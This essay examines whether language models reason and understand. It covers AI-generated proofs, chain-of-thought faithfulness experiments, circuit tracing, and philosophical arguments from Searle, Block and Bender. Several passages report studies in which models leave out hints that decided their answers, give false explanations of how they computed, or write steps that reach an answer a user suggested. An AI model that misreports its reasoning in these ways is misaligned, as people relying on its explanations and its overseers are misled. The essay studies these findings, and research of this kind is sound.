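A forgotten proof may have been in the training text, but that becomes less likely as the number of results grows. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, a question open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bound that each proof sets on circuit size for the key problem. Anthropic's grows as an exponential of (log *n*) to the power 4/3, and OpenAI's as an exponential of (log *n*) to the power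 5/4. If both models had copied the same lost paper, the bounds would presumably have matched.

A checked proof also rules out most of the false alarms described above. There is no answer key to exploit, and if a model could define a concept but not apply it, its proof would have a gap and the kernel would reject the proof. Every step of a Lean proof is valid in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, because it results from applying a rule exactly. The kernel can't show how the model found those steps.

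Critics can still say that we hear only about the successes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed. OpenAI also says that some of the answers it presented for First Proof, a set of research questions whose authors had kept the answers private, were the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.

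The selection would be a serious problem for estimating how often models solve such problems, but it matters much less to whether they can solve them at all. Anyone could get one yes-or-no question in ten right by guessing, but a system that can't do mathematics would not prove the Unique Games Conjecture even in a thousand attempts.

A subtler worry is that laboratories publish solutions to whichever famous problems suit AI. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this suspicion was reasonable until November. In comments reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that people had spent decades naming the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. This is a good answer to the suspicion, though an expert helped more with this proof than with the other two.

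The checking software helps a model write a proof as well as certifying the finished one. Without a checker, a system that gets each line right 99.99% of the time would complete a 76,000-line proof without a mistake about once in 2,000 attempts. If it could run the checker as it went and redo any line that failed, it would finish almost every time. This helps explain how models can produce enormous proofs although earlier ones couldn't list 255 moves of a puzzle. It also means that a model's success with a Lean proof is partly due to Lean. The unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do by itself, since that model had no checker to catch its mistakes.

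### Retrieval or reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that these results are real but doubts that the models reason. His working hypothesis, which he explained to Quanta Magazine, is that they perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model that has absorbed a vast number of worked examples produces text that resembles them, combining pieces until it reaches a plausible result. The text it writes before answering would mainly help it retrieve what it has absorbed. Kambhampati places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

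Bubeck takes the opposite view, telling the magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". Others would defend a weaker claim, that the work is reasoning on any workable definition, whether or not it resembles what people do. If a mathematician had found the unit distance counterexample by trying tools from another field, she would have reached her conclusion through steps that support it, and nobody would doubt that she had been reasoning.

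If Kambhampati is right, models should do best where the training text contains many worked examples and developers can check answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming. They should do worse as problems become less like those examples, even if the underlying rule is simple. If the models are reasoning, their success should depend more on how hard a problem is than on how familiar it looks, at least when they have room to write.

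Some of the ordering results favour Kambhampati. Jiang and Zhai made up words for directions and explained in the prompt how each word related to its opposite. The models they tested did little better than chance. With made-up comparatives, though, the larger Qwen model got 87% right. Perhaps the comparatives were easier because they followed a familiar English pattern, so a made-up word still looked like a comparison. But these models had to answer without written reasoning, so the experiment may show only what they do when they can't work through a problem step by step.

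The proofs are harder for Kambhampati to explain. He can account for the unit distance result fairly well, as known tools retrieved for an unfamiliar purpose. The Riemann proof might also fit his view, since a number theorist quoted by Kakaes says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The new code in the Unique Games proof fits less well, because Moshkovitz knows that literature and had seen nothing like it. Kambhampati could reply that the code is a patchwork of smaller familiar pieces. But mathematicians also build new things from familiar pieces. If retrieval can include choosing thousands of pieces so that each follows from the ones before, then it is a theory of how reasoning works rather than an alternative to reasoning.

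The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes the same point as a joke. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name from 2021 for programs that string words together by probability. Some readers missed the irony and complained that Aaronson was belittling the models.

The proofs also don't support Bubeck's phrase "like a human would". Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the inference from human-level results to human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, without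 training them on it, and in some comparisons these models predicted people's choices about as well. So Centaur's close match to human behaviour is not good evidence that it works as a mind does.

They compare such systems to aeroplanes, which don't fly as birds do. The comparison is fair, but aeroplanes still fly, so it allows that these systems reason in a different way from people. If "reasoning" means doing what human brains do, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't show that Claude reasons. If it means reaching conclusions through steps that support them, the proofs are very strong evidence that these systems reason, at least in mathematics and with whatever help they had.

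Mathematicians could test the two views more fairly than either side has proposed. They could invent a small branch of mathematics with its own objects and rules and keep it off the internet. They would then write two sets of problems that human volunteers find equally hard, one closely resembling existing mathematics and the other not. A model that reasons should do about as well on both sets, while one that retrieves should do much worse on the second, even with plenty of room to write.

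## Whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning it does

Asking a chatbot to show its reasoning is simpler than inventing a branch of mathematics, and most people would try it first. Teachers ask pupils for their working because a bare answer could be copied or guessed. The model that answered "a coffee bean" had written out its working first. If that text records how the model reached its answer, Ruth can read it to see whether the model reasoned. Otherwise, flawless steps are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem, and the backwards step in the coffee-bean answer is weaker evidence that the model didn't reason.

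There are three separate questions about the reasoning a model writes out: whether writing it improves the answers, whether its steps cause the answer, and whether it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Writing can improve the answers even if the other two aren't true, just as humming can help someone do sums although the tune neither contains nor describes the calculation.

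It also matters which text Ruth is reading. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) distinguish the unedited text a model writes before its answer from explanations it gives afterwards, such as the defence of the sugar cube. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the unedited text, so she may be seeing only a summary. Most experiments therefore use open models, whose full text researchers can read and change.

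### Dots and borrowed working

Nobody in this dispute denies that writing before answering improves a model's answers on many problems. The written steps may help because of their content, as the lines of a long multiplication do. They may also help because each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another pass and so more computation.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated these two explanations by having a small model print dots before answering. The model received a list of numbers and had to decide whether any three of them had a sum ending in zero, as 2, 3 and 5 do. In the harder version, each item had three digits, and the sum of each column had to end in zero. With twelve items, a model that answered at once got 66% right, which was close to chance. A model that printed a row of dots first got 100% right, after a fifth as many passes through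 the training data.

A dot carries no information, but the network still computes something at each dot's position. One position can hold the sum of the first and second items, another the sum of the first and third, and the next layer can then check for an item that completes any of these pairs. This works only if the problem splits into parts that the network can compute in parallel. If each step needs the previous step's result, dots can't replace words, because they leave no written result for the next pass to read.

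The model also needed special training, in which half the examples had the pair sums written out. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than a model without them, and commercial models of the time didn't benefit either. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds that larger models now benefit somewhat without such training. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the network had no question to work on yet.

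A model can do useful computation over many tokens without writing any readable steps. If Ruth asks for reasoning and gets none, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't reason.

Incorrect written reasoning can also help a model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct path. The log listed the squares the algorithm had looked at and their distances, so a program could check whether a model's own log recorded a correct search of its maze.

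A model trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct logs solved 79.9% of new mazes, while one trained on the paths alone solved 10.0%. A third model, trained with each maze paired with another maze's log, solved 83.3%, although none of its correct paths followed a valid log. After further training that rewarded correct paths, this model solved 99.5%, still without producing a single valid log, while the model trained on correct logs solved 89.6%.

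Perhaps the irrelevant logs worked as the dots did, by giving the network more positions at which to compute. Nobody has shown this, but the experiment shows that text can improve answers without being about the problem. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in English, because these models were tiny and had learned only mazes. The researchers also changed the logs in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model relied on correct logs and had them swapped just before it answered.

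When the model trained on correct logs solved a maze of a familiar type, its log was valid 97.7% of the time. When a similar model solved mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, its logs were valid only about half the time. So a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the working above it is sound, especially on unfamiliar problems.

### Which steps the answer depends on

To find out whether a step causes the answer, researchers can change the step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for each step of models' solutions to mathematics problems. They altered the numbers in one step slightly, made the model answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with all the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score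 is the average of the two effects, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

score = ½ × (|*N*| + |*S*|)

*N* is the effect with the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the step is necessary. *S* is the effect with the earlier steps altered, which shows whether the step can lead to the answer without much help from them. Suppose that with the earlier steps intact, the original answer has a probability of 90% when the step is intact and 88% when it is altered, so *N* is 0.02. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 60% and 20%, so *S* is 0.40. The score is then 0.21, and the step clearly matters, even though the model could have reached the answer without it.

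On one set of problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored almost nothing (0.005 or less), as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly.

A written step that doesn't change the answer isn't necessarily fake. A person who checks a sum and finds it right has written a step like that too. But Zhao and colleagues found cases in which a check should have changed the model's answer and didn't. When they altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, the model still gave a wrong answer.

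How much the written reasoning affects the answer depends heavily on how hard the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted one wrong step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a small and fairly old model, the planted error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

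The researchers had planted different kinds of error in different sets of questions, which might have explained the gap. To check, they planted altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems with many steps. These errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as in school arithmetic. On the easy problems, the model could evidently reach the answer without relying on what it had written.

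Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its reasoning in three ways. They trained a probe, a small program that guesses the answer from the model's internal activity. They interrupted the model and prompted it to answer immediately. They also had a second language model read the reasoning so far and judge whether the text had reached an answer.

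On multiple-choice questions that mostly tested recall, the probe and the interruption revealed the final answer almost from the start, long before a reader could have told it from the text. The answer was in effect already settled while the model kept writing as if it were still open. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate, as expected if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the rates matched less closely.

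A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Jia and Mu could often tell from Gemma's internal activity whether it would follow a planted error, but pushing that activity in the opposite direction mostly failed to change the outcome. The interruptions are better evidence because they get the answer from the model itself.

Written reasoning can also stop affecting the answer when the question suggests one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that 58% of a model's responses contained at least one step that lastingly changed the answer the model was heading toward. That fell to 15% when the question included a remark such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". With the remark, the model's answer matched the suggested one 95% of the time, up from 37% without it.

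### What the text leaves out

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used hints like that one to test whether written reasoning is truthful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and when the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

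Young repeated the test on 12 open models, which acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They acknowledged hints that appealed to a tendency to please the user about 54% of the time, and hints about staying consistent only 35.5%. Models therefore often leave the hint out of their written reasoning, but this isn't inevitable.

Such texts are usually called *unfaithful*, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that some of them may only be incomplete. A network does many things at once, and any account in words has to leave most of them out. This is a good defence of a text that omits one influence among many, but it is less convincing when the hint determined the answer and the text presents a different argument as the reason.

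Others think we shouldn't read the text as an account of the model's reasoning at all. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares it to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning. *State over Tokens* (2025) goes further and treats the tokens as a way of carrying a computation from one pass to the next, which they can do even if their English meaning doesn't describe that computation.

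In some cases, though, the English meaning clearly does matter, and a row of dots could not replace the words. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein was on that list more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted in the model's reasoning an instruction to avoid Einstein. Some versions gave a mild reason, that pseudoscientists had misused his name, and others gave an alarming one, that he was human and the writer hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the item that had almost always appeared now appeared only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason.

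The researchers next asked the models why Einstein was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the three models gave it as their reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases. With the mild reason, the rates were 14%, 35% and 71%. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of fields. In this experiment the written reasoning caused the answer, but the models' later explanation was usually false. The researchers wrote the planted reasons themselves, so the rates may be different for reasons a model writes.

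Models also write false working when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports solutions to hard mathematics problems that reach their answer through a plainly illogical step. Human checkers confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 when the same model reasoned at length first, and in 2 of 172 by DeepSeek-R1.

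When Claude examined its 13 faulty solutions in a separate conversation, it found an illogical step in every one. The paper presents this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But without extended reasoning, Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its objections are poor evidence that it could tell good steps from bad.

### How well people explain themselves

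In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly all said no.

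They also describe an older experiment, by Norman Maier, that is even closer to the hint tests. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swayed. They typically found the answer within a minute, but fewer than a third said the swaying cord had helped, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said instead that he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

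Those people solved the problem, and presumably reasoned about how a weighted cord would swing, but they were wrong about where the idea had come from. We should therefore expect a system that reasons to give false explanations quite often, so Ruth can't infer from a false explanation that no reasoning occurred. She also can't infer that reasoning did occur, since a system that doesn't reason could give the same explanation.

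The comparison fits explanations a model gives after answering better than reasoning it writes beforehand. Maier's participants explained themselves after solving the problem, as the models did when the researchers asked about Einstein. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, so it is closer to the notes someone makes while working. We judge notes mainly by whether they help, and they can help without recording every thought behind them.

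### Kambhampati and Bubeck on the written steps

In a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. This goes further than saying that the text is sometimes false. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers and ignore what it writes on the way, so that training doesn't push the text towards being valid. The text may look like human working only because the training data contains so much of it.

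They also deny that longer written reasoning means the model is thinking harder. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote until it reached its length limit when they gave it an open grid with no walls. They report an experiment in which showing people the written reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who believes the model reasons as a human would, told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. The magazine points out that OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of another model. Readers can use such a summary to check that the argument makes sense, but not to find out what the original text was like or whether the proof depended on it.

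One testable disagreement is about the word "aha", which reasoning models sometimes write before changing course. Kambhampati and colleagues say it can't mark a sudden realisation, because the only difference on the next pass is one more token in the text. But Boppana and colleagues found that such turning points occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence in an answer shifted a lot. They couldn't consistently match the word to the moment of the shift, so "aha" seems to indicate that the model is unsettled about a question without reliably marking when it changes its answer.

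Kambhampati's group is right that nobody should trust an answer just because the written reasoning reads well. The group also says that the text can have meaning but doesn't have to. The maze experiments support that claim, but they don't show that the text usually lacks meaning. When researchers planted a sentence about Einstein, the answer changed in the way the sentence's meaning would suggest, and on hard problems, planted errors often carried through to the answer.

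Bubeck's description is too generous for a different reason. A model that writes a correct check and then ignores it is not doing what a careful person does, and on easy questions much of the text comes after the answer is fixed. But the text can count as reasoning without describing a hidden human-like process. Under the broad definition that Kempt and Lavie defend, it matters more whether the model uses the text than whether the text accurately reports such a process.

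### A two-step answer with nothing written down

If a model can compute without writing, researchers should look for the steps inside the network. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method called circuit tracing. They prompted the model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

A person would probably think of Texas on the way. The model might have done the same, or it might simply have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin". The researchers distinguished these possibilities in four steps:

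1. They built a replacement model, in which simpler components stand in for parts of the original. As Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain, these components learn to give the same outputs with far fewer active units, called features, which makes them easier to interpret.
2. They labelled each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One group responded to Texas, for example, and another became active when the model was about to name a capital.
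3. They traced which features strengthened which others. The Dallas features activated the Texas features, and the word "capital" activated the features for naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin". A weaker link also ran straight from Dallas to Austin.
4. They went back to the original model and interfered with it. When they suppressed the Texas features and put in those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it became "Atlanta".

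The fourth step matters most because a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The model must have represented the state separately and used that representation to find the state's capital. The direct link shows that memory of the pair also contributed.

This is a small example of reasoning under the neutral definition, because the model reached its conclusion through an intermediate step that supports it. A critic could accurately call it two retrievals in a row, but that would also describe how most people answer the question. The model printed nothing between the question and the answer, so someone who demanded to see its reasoning would have found none.

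### An addition the model describes wrongly

The same team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once, instead of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. One path estimated the size of the total. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a total near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a total ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

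When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They had found nothing like that when they traced its computation. The model had apparently learned to explain addition by predicting the explanations that people write, and had learned to add in a different way.

This is a false account of a method that works, so it supports the lesson of Maier's cords. It also shows how a model's output can mislead someone who has nothing else to go on. The answer was correct and the explanation described a correct way to reach it, so Ruth would have had no reason to doubt that the model had carried the 1.

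Tracing can also reveal a model working backwards. The researchers asked a model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, which the model could not calculate, and told it they had got 4. The model wrote out steps that arrived at 4, but the trace showed that it had used the suggested 4 to choose a value for the cosine that would give that answer. On a similar problem with an easy square root, the trace matched the written steps. So the same model can write out steps in the same style whether or not they reflect its computation.

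### What tracing needs from behaviour

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. The replacement model leaves part of the computation unexplained and can differ from the original, so the experiments on the original model are especially important. Each trace also covers only one short prompt, so it can show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on that occasion, but not how often it takes such steps.

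Friedman and Duede object more generally to attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. They argue that internal findings are too open to different interpretations unless researchers also study what the system does in many different contexts. In one of their cases, a model is writing a rhyming couplet. Its internal activity shows which word it is heading for, say "hat", but the rival word "cat" also influences the line. Williams, whose work they discuss, takes this as a sign that the model hasn't committed to a word as a person with an intention would. Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with a fallback in mind, so the same activity could equally be a sign of good planning.

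They borrow two comparisons from a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover flight. Researchers studying electric fish at first applied electrical signals to the whole animal. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals are mainly for communication, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

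The objection is sound, but it is weaker against the Dallas result than against claims about belief. The label "Texas" already depends on behaviour, because the researchers chose it by seeing which texts activate the feature and tested it by seeing how the answer changed. One trace can't show that the model handles other states, other wordings and longer chains of facts in the same way. Showing that takes the kind of varied testing that Ruth would do from the outside.

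We need internal evidence as well as behaviour, because without the trace people would have believed the model's claim that it carried the 1. Each kind of evidence can also be used to check the other. Someone who adds by carrying will sometimes forget the 1 and be out by ten on 36 + 59, but will hardly ever be out by ten on 32 + 57, which has nothing to carry. A system that combines a rough total with an exact last digit should be out by ten about as often on either kind of sum. A tester could give a model thousands of sums that are hard enough for it to make mistakes, and compare how often it is out by ten on each kind, without asking it to explain any of them.

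## From reasoning to understanding: when the word is justified

Suppose Ruth's chatbot passed every test she could think of, solving new riddles however she worded them, and researchers who traced its internal steps found that it had worked out the answers. She would have to accept that it reasons, but she could still suspect that it only uses the word "coffee" correctly, without understanding what the word is about.

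Some philosophers would not let her separate the two questions. Paul Boghossian holds that people draw an inference only if they take their premises to justify the conclusion. Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that, on accounts like this, a system without beliefs can't reason at all, however good its answers. Many philosophers find this too demanding, because it would exclude much of the reasoning that animals do and that people do unconsciously. But if reasoning requires less, a system might reason well and understand nothing. John Searle gave the best-known argument for that possibility.

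### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he hadn't because it had stored information about restaurants. Supporters claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

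Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

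1. The man does everything that a computer running the program does.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. The computer has nothing he lacks that could supply the understanding.
4. Running a program, whichever program it is, is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle says the details of the program make no difference. For a language model with 70 billion weights, the rules the man follows would mostly be multiplications. At one multiplication a second, he would take more than 200,000 years to produce a reply of 100 tokens, and he would know no more Chinese at the end.

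The best reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

That answer assumes that a system inside a person can't have an ability the person lacks. Suppose the symbols stood for chess positions and the rules produced good moves. A man who had memorised the rules could beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing chess, yet something would be playing it well. Gilestro makes a similar point about brains, in which no single neuron understands anything. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the system fails to understand it. But Searle is right that this doesn't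 show that the system does understand. Playing chess may require only making good moves, while understanding Chinese also seems to require knowing that the word for hamburgers refers to hamburgers.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether something made of different material could understand. He concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind. But he thinks we should withdraw that judgement if we learn that a formal program produced the behaviour.

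We already know that chatbots work by manipulating symbols, so for Searle neither Ruth's evidence nor Daniel's bears on whether they understand. A perfect answer about the sugar cube would also have come from manipulating symbols, so Ruth's example doesn't count against the chatbot. Daniel's five months aren't evidence of understanding either, because any meaning in the replies is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use it.

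### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block also thinks that good behaviour isn't enough, but his reason leaves room for a program to be intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he first improves on the idea that intelligence consists in passing Turing's test. He proposes that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition doesn't depend on a judge thinking of clever questions. It also allows for an intelligent machine that hides its intelligence because it believes showing it would be against its interests.

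Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every possible exchange and finds each reply by searching for whatever the user has typed:

1. The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed.
2. It isn't intelligent, because it only looks up replies.
3. Responding sensibly is therefore not enough, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

One objection to a machine that looks up its replies is that nobody could build it. Suppose a user types 30 messages and has only 1,000 sensible choices for each. The machine would need to store 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Gilestro concludes that any real system that passed a rigorous test would have to be doing something more interesting than looking up replies. Language models are too small to store even their own training text. Gilestro's example is Llama 3.1 70B, which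 takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text was 30 to 100 times larger. Models memorise some passages, but Millière and Buckner note that models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

Block's lookup machine wouldn't fit in the universe, which is a good reason to think that chatbots aren't lookup machines. But Block was asking what intelligence is, so his machine only had to be conceivable. Anyone who objects to its size has in effect accepted his main point, that the machine wouldn't be intelligent even if it did fit. A sensible conversation is then strong evidence of intelligence, and presumably of understanding, but it doesn't constitute either.

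Block imagines Martians whose films we enjoy and whose scientists write for our journals. If psychologists discovered that Martian minds used quite different mechanisms from ours, he argues, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that Martians weren't intelligent. On his view, a chatbot can likewise be intelligent while working very differently from a brain, provided it doesn't work like the lookup machine. The trace showing Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin is the kind of evidence needed to tell the difference.

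On this view, a single failed test means little, since a system can have a capacity without showing it. But if a chatbot solved riddles in their familiar wording and failed whenever Ruth reworded them, that would matter a good deal, because it would suggest the chatbot was looking up answers. Daniel's attachment is almost no evidence that the chatbot understands. Block mentions how easily ELIZA fooled people, and asks whether a machine's ability to think could depend on how gullible its questioners are.

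### The octopus and the catapult

The origin argument starts from how a system learned. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave it a memorable form in 2020, which Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, retell. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how people use the word "tree" and can imitate one of the islanders well enough for small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and starts to talk about it. The octopus has no experience of such things, and according to Bender and Koller it will be lost. Their argument can be put like this:

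1. Understanding a language requires connecting its words to the things they are about.
2. A system trained only on text has encountered only words.
3. Patterns among words can't supply the connection.
4. A system trained only on text therefore doesn't understand language, however fluent it is.

Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, predict that a system of this kind "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so the right sort of failure supports their view. The sugar cube may be an example, since anyone familiar with sugar cubes knows that they don't live up high until someone grinds them. But successes must then count against their view. Coding agents now write and repair software across many files, which involves working with things that didn't exist when their training ended.

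The octopus also explains Daniel's attachment well. An islander could chat with it for months and feel understood, as long as they kept to coconuts and the weather, because the islander would supply the meaning. By this account, Daniel's five months count as evidence of understanding only in moments like the catapult request, when he said something new and a reply based on familiar patterns would have gone wrong.

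The third premise is the weakest. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus could represent, but they point out that it could hypothesize about what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

A much simpler system has done something similar. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then use a probe to read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the model's internal record of a square, its next move changed to suit the altered board, so it was evidently using the record to choose its moves. Millière and Buckner add that the model seems to keep track of the board with a large collection of rough rules,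 some of which conflict. Othello is also far simpler than the real world. Even so, the model built a representation of the board from lists of moves alone.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could connect words to something new. They showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly and easterly positions, it could describe southerly and westerly ones correctly. It also succeeded when they rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, so it could work out the rest from a few examples. An octopus that knew this much could come ashore and soon find its way around after seeing a few labelled objects.

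Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to systems trained on text alone, and many current chatbots also learn from images.

### Whether training explains understanding away

Other versions of the origin argument don't depend on what a system has seen. Grzankowski and colleagues divide them into arguments that a model's training explains its behavior without a mind and arguments that the training rules a mind out.

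The first kind works only if training and a mind are rival explanations, and training is the better one. Often the two are compatible, just as a description of a person's neurons is compatible with the claim that the person is reasoning. Predicting the next token involves a huge number of different tasks, including tasks in logic, such as continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model might fail to learn any logic from such examples, but nothing about the training prevents it from learning some.

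When the explanations do compete, the one that doesn't attribute a mind to the model is simpler because it assumes less. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this explanation fits anything a model might write, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will solve. But if a model can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict that it will succeed on new stories about people with mistaken beliefs.

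They accept that the origin argument works in some cases. Training text is full of people describing their feelings, which plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions without having feelings. The same probably applies to some of the replies Daniel values most. A chatbot could write "I understand how hard this must be" to anyone with a sick father, so its training is enough to explain the sentence. Training less easily explains a question that fits only Daniel's situation, such as whether "doing better" meant that his father was no longer in pain.

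The second kind of argument is that understanding requires a history that models lack. In 2021, Bender and colleagues argued that a model's writing can't draw on a picture of what its reader is thinking, because the model never learned by exchanging thoughts with anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model trained on people's preferences between replies may well learn to represent what people want and think. They add that nobody knows enough about minds to say which histories are necessary. This is a strong answer to anyone who claims to have proved that chatbots can't understand, but it leaves open whether they do.

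### Understanding as being interpretable

Searle, Block and Bender all look for something behind a system's behaviour. Another tradition holds that nothing further is needed. Daniel Dennett called its best-known method the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits, but it is far easier to ask what it is trying to achieve. For Dennett, if treating something as having a mind predicts its behaviour well, we are justified in doing so. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed related theories, on which having a mind is a matter of being interpretable as a largely rational speaker with largely true beliefs. Applied to chatbots, the argument is:

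1. A system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour.
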